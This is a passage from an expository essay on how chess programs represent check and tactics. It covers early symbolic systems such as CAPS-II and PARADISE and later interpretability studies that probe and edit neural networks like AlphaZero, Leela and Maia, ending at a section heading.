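Berliner tested CAPS-II on the first 200 problems in a popular book of chess tactics, allowing five minutes for each. He compared it with TECH, a program that searched exhaustively, and with a human Class A player, who was well above average among tournament players. On the 196 problems without partial credit, CAPS-II solved 93 and TECH solved 86.

TECH and CAPS-II did well on very different problems, which the totals don't show. TECH solved every problem that needed a search of one or two plies (a ply is a move by one side), but none that needed six or more. CAPS-II solved 24 of those deeper problems but failed on some of the shallowest. The human did better than CAPS-II overall, though CAPS-II solved some problems that the human missed.

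CAPS-II could look far ahead because it considered few moves. It averaged about 1.5 continuations per position on the textbook problems and 3 in complete games, compared with 5 or 6 for standard programs. In the hardest problem it solved, it found a combination of five moves by each side after examining 897 positions. It did less well in complete games. It knew little about quiet positions and still lacked some tactical patterns, so it occasionally blundered and lost whatever it had gained.

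### A pattern in PARADISE

David Wilkins took the approach further in the late 1970s with PARADISE, a program for finding winning attacks in sharp middlegame positions. Its knowledge was held in about 200 rules, each pairing a pattern with an action to take when the pattern matched.

One of the simpler rules looks for trapped pieces. Suppose a black knight is on a1, with a white pawn on a2, a white king on d1 and a white bishop on c1. The rule has a variable for the enemy piece, which the program tries to fill with the knight. The rule first checks that the knight has no safe move. Its only moves are to b3, where the pawn would take it, and c2, where the king would. The rule then checks that White cannot already win the knight, which is true because nothing attacks a1 yet. It therefore proposes attacking the knight, with the threat of winning it. Other knowledge in the program has to turn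 that proposal into a move. Here the bishop can go to b2, where it attacks a1 and the knight cannot take it.

The pattern would also match in another corner or with a trapped bishop. Its conditions include "safe square" and "can be won", which the program must work out from the pieces' moves, so the pattern depends on a symbolic model of the board.

PARADISE turned such suggestions into plans that set out what to try next and what to do after different replies. It could then follow a plan for several moves without repeating its full analysis at every position. It solved one combination 19 plies deep after examining only 109 positions. This took 20 minutes, or about 11 seconds per position.

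### Programs that learn their patterns

In CAPS-II and PARADISE, people wrote the patterns by hand, but Berliner suggested one way for a program to add its own. A queen check that fails because the enemy guards the checking square will keep failing until something relevant changes, but CAPS-II would search it again each time. He proposed that the program store a "lemma", consisting of the bad move and the pieces, squares and lines that made it bad. If the same move came up later and none of these had changed, the program could skip it. A lemma would be a template that the program had extracted from its own search. Berliner had not implemented the idea by 1975, and he recognised that it could wrongly rule out a check, because a defended piece that played no part in the original failure might later lose its defender and make the check worth playing.

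A program called Morph learned patterns from complete games. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) describes it as an attempt to build a player closer to psychological accounts of human chess. Morph looks only one move ahead. It uses its patterns to rate the position after each legal move, then chooses the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest-rated position. Some patterns record the balance of material, such as being two pawns up and a rook down. Others are graphs showing which pieces attack or defend other pieces and squares. Each pattern has a weight between 0 and 1, an estimate of how well the game should go from positions that match it. After every game, Morph adjusts the weights and creates, deletes or generalises patterns.

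In such a graph, the open-file board would have a link showing that the black rook attacks the white king. With the pawn on e4, the link would run from the rook to the pawn instead. A pattern that mentioned only the pieces and the link would match on any file. But building the graph requires working out the attacks first, so Morph might learn how serious a check is without having to learn what a check is. The 1991 account mentions encouraging early signs but gives no measure of the program's strength.

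Inductive logic programming comes closer to learning the definition itself. The program searches for logical rules that fit labelled examples. One standard test problem, from the late 1980s, uses boards with a white king, a white rook and a black king, where White is to move. The program has to learn which boards are illegal, for example those where the kings are next to each other or the rook is attacking the black king. The rook position is illegal because Black could not have ended the previous move in check.

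The rook can attack the black king only when they share a file or rank. A program that treated every such board as an attack would be wrong only in the rare cases where the white king stands between them. If it learned this rule and the one about neighbouring kings, it would misjudge only about one random board in 220, so a few hundred examples might include just one or two that reveal the mistake. The learned rule would have the same fault as a detector that ignored the pawn on e4, though anyone could find the fault by reading the rule.

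Later researchers used inductive logic programming to learn definitions of forks, pins and discovered attacks. In the 2020s Abhijeet Krishnan and Chris Martens used it to learn short, readable rules for chess tactics from examples. Programs of this type usually start with relations that a programmer has supplied, such as "attacks" or "in check". Like Morph, they learn how to combine these relations, and conventional code determines when each one holds.

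### Were any of these programs based on frames?

Several of these designs contain parts of what Minsky called a frame. Gobet and Simon's templates have slots. Plans in PARADISE contain expectations about how the opponent might reply. A goal state in CAPS-II connects a type of situation to suitable moves, and the program has rules for switching to another state when the current one fails.

CAPS-II even produced the kind of advice Minsky wanted from his "fork" frame. If the program loses a knight because an enemy piece attacked the knight and king together, the Causality Facility can suggest moving the king beforehand or guarding the square from which the attack came. Minsky imagined that a program would retrieve such advice from a stored description of forks, but CAPS-II derived it from the line of play that had gone wrong.

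None of these programs combined slots, expectations, default values and links to alternative frames in one stored description of check. Default values would have helped little, because a program cannot guess whether a line is clear. CAPS-II enters its KING IN CHECK state, the part of its design that most resembles a frame, only after a rule has recognised the check.

### Why fast search displaced them

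By 1991 exhaustive search had taken programs to grandmaster strength, disproving Berliner's belief that the standard design had reached its limits. Levinson and colleagues were by then asking what else chess could offer artificial intelligence. One of them, Jonathan Schaeffer, observed that no competitive chess program used the field's special languages or methods of representing knowledge, because they were too slow. Faster programs won more games, so a programmer had more to gain from speeding up the move generator by 10% than from years of work on a program that could learn.

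Faster computers favoured exhaustive search because extra depth cannot help a program that never considers the right move. A selective program does gain more depth from the same increase in speed. With 3 continuations per position, a tenfold faster computer adds about two plies, compared with about 1.4 for 5.5 continuations. But CAPS-II tried all legal moves only at the start of its search, or when the king was in check. Elsewhere it relied on its patterns, and a faster computer would not supply any that were missing. TECH's failures came mostly from lack of time, so better hardware reduced them without any new chess knowledge.

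Handwritten knowledge could also be wrong. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build the chess machine Deep Thought, reported in the same paper that chess experts had revised its evaluation function several times with little improvement, and had occasionally made the machine play worse. Schaeffer still expected conventional methods to fall short of the human world champion for a long time. Six years later Deep Blue, which Hsu also helped build, beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match.

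A few programmers kept working with patterns, including Steven Edwards, who began describing his engine Symbolic in 2003. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Symbolic*, the engine combines pattern recognition and planning with search and can explain in ordinary language how it chose a move. It has played in several online tournaments, where it won at least one game by checkmate.

By 1991 Wilkins had concluded that chess was no longer a good game for studying these questions, because it was small enough for brute force to dominate. He recommended Go, or a contest in which programs learned the rules of a new game only when the match began, so that programmers would have no time to tune them. Hsu, still working with chess, proposed that people tell the program which features were important, such as an isolated pawn, and that statistics from a large collection of games determine how much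 each feature was worth.

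## Can check be read from the activations of a self-taught network?

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns without even the human help that Hsu proposed. It starts with the rules of chess and a network with random weights, and learns only by playing against itself. Anything in its network that corresponds to check would therefore have developed during training.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) was the first large study of what a self-taught network represents. McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for check and about 200 other properties of a position. When AlphaZero plays, it combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the most promising lines of play. They probed only the network, so whatever they found was available before the program searched any moves.

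### The network and the probe

The network always receives the position from the point of view of the side to move. Besides the twelve grids that mark the current pieces, its input has grids for earlier positions, castling rights and similar details. None of these grids marks attacks, which recent Stockfish versions do include in their input. On the open-file board, the network therefore has to compute that the rook attacks the white king.

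The grids pass through 20 residual blocks. Each block computes an adjustment and adds it to its input, so information can pass through largely unchanged. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout a training run of one million steps, so they could compare stages of training as well as blocks.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The function for check returns 1 if the side to move is in check and 0 if not. It therefore returns 1 for the open-file board and 0 for the board with the pawn on e4. The function for a pawn pinned to its own king returns 0 for the first board and 1 for the second. The paper uses 116 functions written for the study and 93 more from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation.

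The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers chose equal numbers of positive and negative examples, with up to 100,000 positions for training and separate sets for tuning and testing. Some concepts are rare, so the smallest training set had about 50,000 positions.

The probe for check is a logistic regression:

g(z) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

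Here z is the list of 16,384 activations from one block, w holds a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum of the activations, plus b, into a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "check". Training adjusts w and b to reduce the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. The network does not change. Each combination of concept, block and saved copy of the network has its own probe.

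The score is twice the probe's accuracy on the test positions, minus 1. Guessing scores 0, a perfect probe scores 1, and one that is 95% accurate scores 0.9. A detector that always output "no check" would score 0 on a balanced test.

### What the controls rule out

The pieces on the board determine whether there is a check, so the input already contains the answer. Later layers cannot add information to it, but they can put the answer into a form that a simple probe can use. The scores measure how well they do this.

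The researchers therefore trained probes on the raw input as a control. The running example shows why such a probe should struggle. It has four boards, with the white king on e1 or d1 and the black rook on e8 or d8, and the king is in check when both pieces are on the same file. A linear probe on the grids for the current pieces adds up a fixed weight for each piece on each square. Between them, the two boards with check contain the same pieces on the same squares as the two boards without check, so the totals for the two pairs are equal. This means no weights can put both checks above the threshold and both other boards below it. If a probe succeeds on such boards at a later block, the network must have combined the king's position with the rook's.

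A network with random weights also combines neighbouring squares, and some of its 16,384 combinations might happen to be useful. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) pointed out in their journal article *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that their plots include this baseline, because the first saved copy of the network is untrained. For many concepts, the scores were low both for this untrained copy and for the raw input. A further control used random targets, which the probes could not predict at any block or stage of training.

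### What the probes found

In the trained network, probes read check more and more accurately over the early blocks. The related concepts followed different courses:

| Concept | What it records | Probe accuracy in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Check | The side to move is in check | Rises over the early blocks |
| Queen capture | A player can capture the enemy queen | Rises over the early blocks to a high level |
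| Threats | Stockfish 8's score for threats to pieces | Relatively low, with a peak in an early block and then a sharp fall |
| Mate threat | The opponent could give checkmate at once if the side to move passed | High, and rises throughout the network |

For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Accuracy typically levelled off after the network's tenth block. A second training run, started from different random weights, gave much the same results.

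The network may detect threats despite the low probe scores for them, because Stockfish's score also reflects how heavily it weights each threat, and AlphaZero may weight them differently. The fall in probe scores in later blocks suggests that the network uses information about threats in a further calculation and then either discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so examining only the last block would have missed this information.

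AlphaZero's network is not public, so other researchers could not repeat the study on it. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) used Leela networks with almost the same design and also 20 residual blocks. They applied the same kind of probe to 12 copies from different stages of training and got very similar results. Check was the first concept to become strongly readable, followed by threats to either queen. They also ran a control with random labels, for the same purpose as McGrath's. So a second self-taught system, with its own training games, also learned to represent something closely related to check.

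### Why a distant check takes several blocks

Each block contains two 3 × 3 convolutions. A convolution computes new numbers for a square from that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Information can therefore travel one square per convolution, or two squares per block. The network needs several blocks to carry information about a rook's attack from one side of the board to the other.

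McGrath and colleagues saw this when they examined the activations without choosing a concept in advance. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the 256 numbers on each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called factors. This gave 36 factors per block, 720 in total. Some appeared to show where a player's bishops and queens could move. In the first layer, these factors covered moves of at most three squares, and only towards the upper right of the board. Longer diagonal moves appeared in later layers.

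In a network that applies one convolution before its first block, the reach is three squares after the first block, five after the second and seven after the third. The rook on e8 is seven squares from the king on e1, so an activation on the king's square could not depend on the rook until the third block.

An activation halfway between the king and the rook could depend on both pieces sooner. After the first block, though, an activation on the fourth rank depends only on ranks 1 to 7, and one on the fifth rank only on ranks 2 to 8. No activation yet depends on both pieces, so a linear probe, which adds activations together, has the same problem as on the raw input. The second block is the earliest at which a probe could reliably separate the four boards above. Checks at close range should become readable first, because an activation can depend on both pieces after fewer layers. This would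 produce the gradual rise that McGrath and colleagues found, even if the network applied one exact rule to every check.

Two other findings look like parts of such a rule. Some first-layer activations responded to either a rook or a queen on a given square, and others to either a bishop or a queen. Stockfish's programmers grouped the pieces the same way in their test for check, but here the grouping emerged from training. In the third layer, one factor appeared to count the enemy pieces that could move to each square. If that count is right for the king's square, the king is in check whenever it is above zero. The count would be one for the open-file board and zero with the pawn on e4.

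Nobody has shown that the network uses the factor in this way. McGrath and colleagues chose these examples by looking at pictures of the factors on sample positions, and they cautioned that such interpretations need quantitative tests. They could not explain most of the factors in later layers. The rise in accuracy is also limited evidence, because a convolutional network that stored a separate template for each distance would need the same number of blocks to combine information about the two pieces.

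### Does reading a mate threat show look-ahead?

McGrath and colleagues concluded, more boldly, that the network itself looks at least one move ahead instead of leaving this entirely to the search. Their evidence was that probes detected mate threats, which depend on what the opponent could do next, more accurately in deeper layers. Training encourages looking ahead because the policy learns to predict the moves that the search ranks highly, and the search has already examined their consequences.

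Suppose the white king stands on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, with the black rook on e8 and the black king on h7. White is not in check, but if White passed, the rook could give checkmate on e1, because it would attack along the first rank and White's own pawns would block the other escape squares. If the h-pawn were on h3 instead, the king could escape to h2 and there would be no mate threat.

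A network could find this threat by look-ahead, representing the board with the rook on e1 and testing White's replies. Or it could recognise a pattern in the current position, with a king on g1, three pawns in front of it, and an enemy rook with a clear path to an unguarded first rank. Matching this pattern would also give the right answer when the pawn is on h3. Both methods need several blocks to gather information from across the board, so accuracy should rise with depth in either case.

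In most positions from ordinary games, the opponent is nowhere near giving mate, so a probe tested on them could score well above zero by a still cruder method, reading how many enemy pieces are close to the king. Pairs of positions that differ only in whether the pawn is on h2 or h3 would be a much harder test, because general pressure on the king would hardly change.

A second piece of evidence came from a probe's errors. McGrath and colleagues trained the probe to predict Stockfish 8's overall score from the network's tenth block, then examined the positions where it was most wrong. In 12 of these the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its static score because its search will find them. The network's activations apparently reflected them. This is good evidence that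 the network detects available captures, but it could detect that one piece attacks another without representing the position after the capture.

In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues were more cautious, writing that one-step planning "is arguably encoded". The probes show that information about the opponent's immediate threats is present without any search. Researchers have to intervene on the network's calculation to find out whether it gets this information by working through moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used such interventions to study longer look-ahead in Leela.

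### Templates in the game of Hex

Players of the board game Hex already use the word "template", whereas in chess people have to decide what would count as one. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. Pieces are never moved or captured. The simplest template is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other, so the connection is safe.

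In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AlphaZero-type program playing on a 9 × 9 board represents and uses nine such patterns. Its main network had eight layers of 512 units. For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards. The positive examples contained the pattern somewhere on the board, along with random enemy pieces, while the negative examples had the pattern's pieces scattered so that a probe could not succeed by counting pieces.

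Their control also scrambled the board by moving the contents of every cell to another cell, using the same rearrangement for every board. They trained new probes on the network's activations for these boards. The scrambled boards carry the same information, but the pieces of a bridge are no longer next to the right empty cells. If a probe did equally well on them, its success would not depend on what the network had learned about Hex. The researchers subtracted the control's accuracy from the original accuracy and called the difference selectivity.

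This control showed low selectivity for ladders, patterns in which one player keeps threatening to connect to an edge and the other keeps blocking. Probes detected ladders easily on normal boards, but they also did well on the scrambled ones. Lovering and colleagues suggested that ladders occur in so few places along the edges that a probe can learn the arrangements for itself. Selectivity was high for most of the other patterns.

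High selectivity does not show that the network has one general detector for each template. A bridge in a fixed orientation fits in fewer than 81 places on a 9 × 9 board, so about 2,000 training boards would include most placements many times. A network with a separate unit for every placement could pass the test, just as 896 templates could cover every rook check.

To test whether the program used the patterns, the researchers built 100 boards for each one. On each board, the program would win with the right reply and lose otherwise. By the end of training, it passed these tests for all the patterns that help a player connect. However, the test results differed from the probe results in two ways.

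The Hex program's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. It passed more tests with search than with the policy alone, and its results with search improved first. Lovering and colleagues concluded that the program first finds a pattern by trying moves in search, and that the network learns the pattern later, as it is trained to predict the search's choices. CHREST's simulated chess players also combined imagined moves with stored answers, but its designers supplied those answers, whereas the Hex network seems to have learned its features from the results of search.

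The program also neglected some patterns that people consider important. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player effectively owns already. Playing in either wastes a move, yet the fully trained program did so in about a quarter of the tests. Probes read these patterns less well than the others. The program gains little from using them, because its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, and a wasted move does not change the result of a game that is already won. A failure to act on a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the network cannot recognise it.

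Lovering and colleagues compared their results with McGrath's AlphaZero study. In Hex, patterns that decide the game at once were most readable in the last layers, and patterns with a long-term effect in the middle layers. They judged from McGrath's plots that check was also most readable in relatively late layers, while material imbalance was more readable in earlier ones. This is compatible with check becoming more readable over the early blocks, provided that the information then persists.

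### Could the probes be reading something other than check?

A probe can succeed by detecting a different property that usually accompanies check. For example, a player in check has few legal moves, and information about legal moves is useful to the network because its policy must choose among them. The opponent has also usually just moved a piece towards the king, which the network can detect because its input includes earlier positions. Testing the probe on new positions from the same kind of games does not remove this problem, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledged.

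Even a detector that relies on a poor correlate of check can get a respectable score. The earlier detector looks only at e4 and reports check whenever that square is empty. If half the test boards had the fully open file and the rest were divided equally among the other 63 arrangements, it would be right on every check and on 32 of the 63 other arrangements. Its accuracy would be about 75%, and its score about 0.5.

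The two example boards would help to show whether a probe detects check or only a shortage of legal moves. White has very few legal moves on either board, so a probe that detected only the number of moves would probably classify both as check. None of the chess studies described so far tested probes for check on such matched pairs.

Probe errors can also make a good representation look bad. McGrath and colleagues imagined a set of activations, one for each square, that marks an enemy queen when it can be captured. A sparse probe might keep only the weights for squares where this often happens and miss captures elsewhere. If the network marked a checked king in the same way, a probe might cover g1, where kings often stand after castling, but not a6. The probe would then detect check only on common squares, even though the network represents it on all of them.

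Hammersborg and Strümke found a hint that a network might infer part of a position from the rest. They trained a new network to imitate Leela's policy, together with a module that hid pieces from it and received a small penalty for everything left visible. In one puzzle with checkmate in one move, the module gave low importance to the king about to be mated. When the researchers moved this king to a less usual square, its importance rose. They suspected that the network had inferred, without seeing the king, that it was in its usual place beside a rook. That would be a default value in Minsky's sense, and relying on it could cause errors in detecting check. But the penalty encouraged such inferences, the evidence comes from two positions, and Leela's own network always receives the whole board.

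*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea of memorised patterns on a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. Lomasov and colleagues probed it for six strategic concepts, such as open lines and knight outposts (well-placed knights), in standard positions and in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces on the back rank. Probes trained on standard positions were less accurate on Chess960, with accuracy for knight outposts falling from 84% to 72%. They concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

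The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The fall is given as 10–20% in the abstract, but the results for the most accurate type of probe show falls of 4 to 11 percentage points. The probes were trained on standard positions, so some of the loss may come from the probes rather than the network. The study used only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept. Strategic concepts are also partly matters of judgement, whereas the definition of check is the same in both games. The study does suggest a useful test, since a probe for general rook checks should work just as well when the pieces start in unfamiliar places.

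The same researchers found that accuracy fell from 70–85% in early layers to 50–65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers. They described the later layers as increasingly alien. The information may have changed form or no longer be needed, as McGrath suggested for threats. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which studied AlphaZero itself, reports a similar contrast in late layers. Its concept vectors, directions in the activations that should separate positions with a concept from those without it, met all their constraints for the presence of each kind of piece, but only 40–80% for Stockfish's score comparing the two sides' bishops. These results concern other properties, so they neither confirm nor undermine the finding for check.

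### Does the network use what the probes read?

A probe could read check accurately even if the network did not use that information to choose moves. AlphaZero's training makes it less likely that the information goes unused. The policy has an output for every conceivable move, legal or not, and it learns to match the search, which includes only legal moves. On the open-file board, a policy that did not account for check would put probability on moving the king to e2, which is illegal. McGrath and colleagues noted that the network begins to put most of its probability on legal moves very early, while it is still learning from random games.

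This explains why the network might distinguish the two example boards, but not which activations do so. The network could learn that e2 is unsafe, and handle every other illegal move the same way, without the single yes-or-no signal the probe reads.

McGrath and colleagues tried to relate concepts to AlphaZero's output by predicting its value estimate from six of Stockfish's scores. Material became important to the prediction early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important later. But the predictions didn't use the activations that the probes had read. The result therefore shows that AlphaZero's value estimates came to agree with familiar chess concepts, but not that it used those activations to produce them.

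Later researchers have turned more often to interventions and ablations, mainly in transformers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes an ablation study of a small chess network in which a single component appears to suppress aimless knight moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that in a Leela transformer, learned preferences can override the results of look-ahead, so a network may compute something relevant and still act against it. The corresponding experiment for check would change the activations that a probe reads on the open-file board and test whether the policy started to allow moves that leave the king attacked. The change would have to leave the apparent position of the rook, the king and the squares between them unaltered.

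## Does a network recognise a tactic as one pattern or assemble it from parts?

A successful probe for check doesn't show whether the network has one general detector or hundreds of narrow ones. It is equally unclear how networks recognise tactics that combine several threats, such as a knight fork of the king and queen. A network might store the fork as one pattern, or it might register the check and the attack on the queen separately and combine them. Research from 2026 investigates this by breaking a network's activations into simpler units and by editing the board so that only one of the two threats remains.

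### Extracting sparse features

Most of this research uses transformers that keep a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Attention layers carry information from one square to another, and feed-forward layers process each square separately. BT4, a recent Leela network, has 15 layers of each type and 1,024 numbers per square. Few of those numbers mean anything on their own, because the network represents more properties than it has numbers and spreads each property over many of them.

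To separate the properties, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained a substitute for every layer of BT4. The substitute for a feed-forward layer is a transcoder:

z = TopK(W<sub>E</sub>x + b<sub>E</sub>), ŷ = W<sub>D</sub>z + b<sub>D</sub>

Here x is the list of 1,024 numbers for one square as it enters the layer. The weights W<sub>E</sub> and constants b<sub>E</sub> turn it into 16,384 candidate features. TopK keeps the 30 largest and sets the others to zero. W<sub>D</sub> and b<sub>D</sub> then convert those 30 into ŷ, which training brings as close as possible to the layer's real output. With so few features active at a time, each one tends to stand for something a person can describe.

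The substitute for an attention layer also has 16,384 features. The activation of one of these on square i is

z<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>

where v<sub>j</sub> is a single number read from square j, and A<sub>ij</sub> is the share of attention that square i gives to square j. Because the activation is a sum over squares, researchers can see where it came from. If such a feature carried the rook's attack to e1 on the open-file board, most of its activation on e1 should come from e8.

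The substitutes don't capture everything the network computes. Their typical error is up to 30% of the size of the real output, and for some attention layers they account for little more than 60% of its variation. Their features are still much easier to interpret than the network's own units. Three chess players rated how consistent each feature's or unit's activations were from 1 to 5, without knowing which type they were rating. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the original feed-forward units 2.05.

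### Testing features against written rules

To interpret a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active, guessed what they had in common, and wrote the guess down as a rule that a program could test. They then measured precision, the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall, the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. They counted a feature as active if it exceeded 10% of its maximum. Some of their results were:

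| Squares described by the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Squares with an enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares next to the player's own king | 100% | 54.9% |
| Squares the player's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares from which an enemy rook or queen could give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Squares next to the enemy king where a queen could give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

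The feature for rook and queen checks comes from an attention layer about halfway through the network. Under its rule, a square counts if an enemy rook or queen could reach it within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way, and would give check from there. The feature therefore concerns possible future checks rather than whether the king is in check now.

The rule does not separate the two example boards. A black rook on e2 would attack the king on e1. If the file is open, the rook can reach e2 in one move. If the white pawn is on e4, the rook can take it and then continue to e2. The rule holds for e2 in both cases, so a feature that followed it exactly would be active on both boards, although the king is in check on only one.

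The feature clearly depends on the lines leading to the king. Lin and colleagues found that it had a precision of 98.3%, and although high precision can also mean that a rule is too easy to satisfy, that is not the explanation here. A queen attacks at most 27 of the board's 64 squares, so a rook or queen could check a given king from at most 27 squares. A feature that was active on random squares would therefore have a precision of at most 42%.

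### Low recall and the idea of a single detector

The feature has a recall of 39.5%, so it is inactive on about three in five of the squares that fit its rule. Either the network has other detectors for these threats or it misses most of them.

Lin and colleagues attribute low recall largely to feature splitting, in which the extraction method splits one property into several narrower features. Suppose a network had one exact detector for rook checks on every file. A transcoder with thousands of features might learn eight of them, one for each file. Each would have a precision of 100% and, if checks were equally common on all files, a recall of 12.5%. But a network that stored a separate template for each file would produce the same figures. Low recall therefore shows that no single sparse feature covers all these threats, but it does not establish whether the network has a single detector.

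A feature may also miss checks for more mundane reasons. The written rule may be broader than the property that activates the feature. A weak activation counts as none if it is below the 10% threshold. In a transcoder, a signal for check also disappears if 30 other features on the same square are stronger. The pattern of misses would be more informative than their number. If a feature missed only the checks on particular files, it would look like a template, whereas misses spread over the whole board would suggest a threshold or a badly written rule.

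### Taking a checkmate apart

In a position that Lin and colleagues examined in detail, White has a queen on h3 and a bishop on d3, and can give checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The black king cannot recapture because the bishop guards h7. A black rook on f7 would defend the pawn, but a black knight on g7 is in the way. The tactic therefore depends on both an open line for the bishop and a blocked line for the rook, the same distinction that separates the two example boards.

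BT4 normally finds such moves. It solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. In this position, however, its policy gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for taking on d7 with the queen.

The researchers found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8 (counting from 0), that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When they cut this connection in all three, the probability of the mate fell by about a fifth, from 28.75% to 23.35%. They then steered the same features, which means adding a multiple of each feature's own contribution to the activations. A multiple of −1 removes the contribution, and −2 also pushes equally far in the opposite direction. With −2, the probability fell to 0.7%.

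Cutting the connection is the cleaner test, and it had a modest effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network spreads the same information over features in several layers, so the rest can compensate when a few are missing. In support, they found that the three features add nearly the same pattern to the activations, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions, and random pairs average 0.17). The fall to 0.7% shows that the mate is sensitive to this direction, but it is a poor measure of how much the bishop normally contributes, because reversing a feature may produce activations that no real board would.

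A second intervention tested the blocked line. One feature, which marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank, was active on the knight's square, g7, but not on h7 behind it. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there. The probability of the mate fell to 9.32%, and features for queen attacks on h7 weakened or switched off. In this position, at least, the network seems to combine separate information about the bishop, the rook and the knight blocking the rook.

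The third intervention fits less well with an exact calculation of checkmate. White also has a pawn on g2, which has no bearing on whether the queen gives mate on h7. The probability of the mate rose to 91.7% when the researchers removed this pawn, and to 90.6% when they left it on the board but ablated the feature that marks White's own pawns on that square. The close agreement is good evidence that they had identified the pawn feature correctly. But a procedure that applied the definition of checkmate would ignore the pawn. Either BT4 detects the mate and gives it too little weight, or it adds up clues without fully testing for mate. Lin and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation, in which the pawn makes White's position seem secure and biases the network towards cautious moves.

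Ablating the pawn feature also moved the activation of the feature for rook and queen checks from g2, in front of White's king, to g7, the next occupied square up the file. This is similar to the test of taking the pawn off e4, and it suggests that the feature responds to which pieces stand on the line as well as to the line itself. This is only one example, from a position in which the network plays unusually badly.

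### Features for check in Maia-3

Some sparse features appear to concern check itself. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced a transformer design that they used for both Leela and Maia-3, a family of networks that predict the moves of human players at a chosen rating. They trained a transcoder on two of the eight feed-forward layers in an early version of Maia-3, which gave 8,192 features, and labelled the first 20 from each layer. The order of the features is arbitrary, so these 40 are roughly a random sample.

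One feature is active for an enemy rook that is checking the player's king, so on the open-file board it should be active on e8. Another marks squares where the player's knight could move to give check. Others respond to an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, or to an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back rank.

Monroe and colleagues wrote the labels after looking at the boards and squares where each feature was most active. They marked at least six of the 40 features as uninterpretable and did not measure precision or recall. Labels made this way can be too specific. For example, a feature might respond to any enemy rook on the king's file, and most strongly when the line is clear. Its most active examples would all be checks, but it would still be weakly active when a pawn blocks the line. The label "rook checking the king" would describe only its strongest responses.

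If the labels are accurate, the network seems to divide checks by piece and by whether they are present or merely possible. The labels of two of the 40 features mention check explicitly. At that rate, the transcoder would have about 400 such features, although 40 is far too small a sample for a good estimate. As with Leela, feature splitting could explain some of the variety among check features.

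### Do sparse features for a tactic affect play?

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, an earlier network that also predicts human moves at a chosen rating. They used rules to label positions for 172 concepts, including the knight fork, which they defined as an unpinned knight attacking at least two enemy pieces worth more than itself. For each concept, they ranked 16,384 sparse features by how well each distinguished positions with the concept from those without it, and kept the top 100.

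They then amplified some of these features in positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. In the lowest rating band, the network had found the best move 14.4% of the time. Amplifying the relevant features raised this to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. These are averages over 71 concepts, most of which are simpler than a fork. One example is a threat to a piece on a particular square.

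The features therefore influence play, but the experiment does not show how many of them the network needs to recognise a fork. Jiao and colleagues chose the cut-off of the top 100 features, and adjusted the number they amplified for each concept and rating. The network might rely on one good detector and some weakly correlated features, or on dozens of parts. The researchers also averaged the activations over the whole position before extracting features, so they could not connect a feature to the square of the knight or its targets.

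When a network like Maia-2 overlooks a fork while imitating a low-rated player, the information is often present but has too little effect on its choice of move. Probes detected the tested concepts in Maia-2 with about 96% accuracy whether it was imitating weak or strong players. Retraining only its final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band to 82.8%.

### Removing half of a fork

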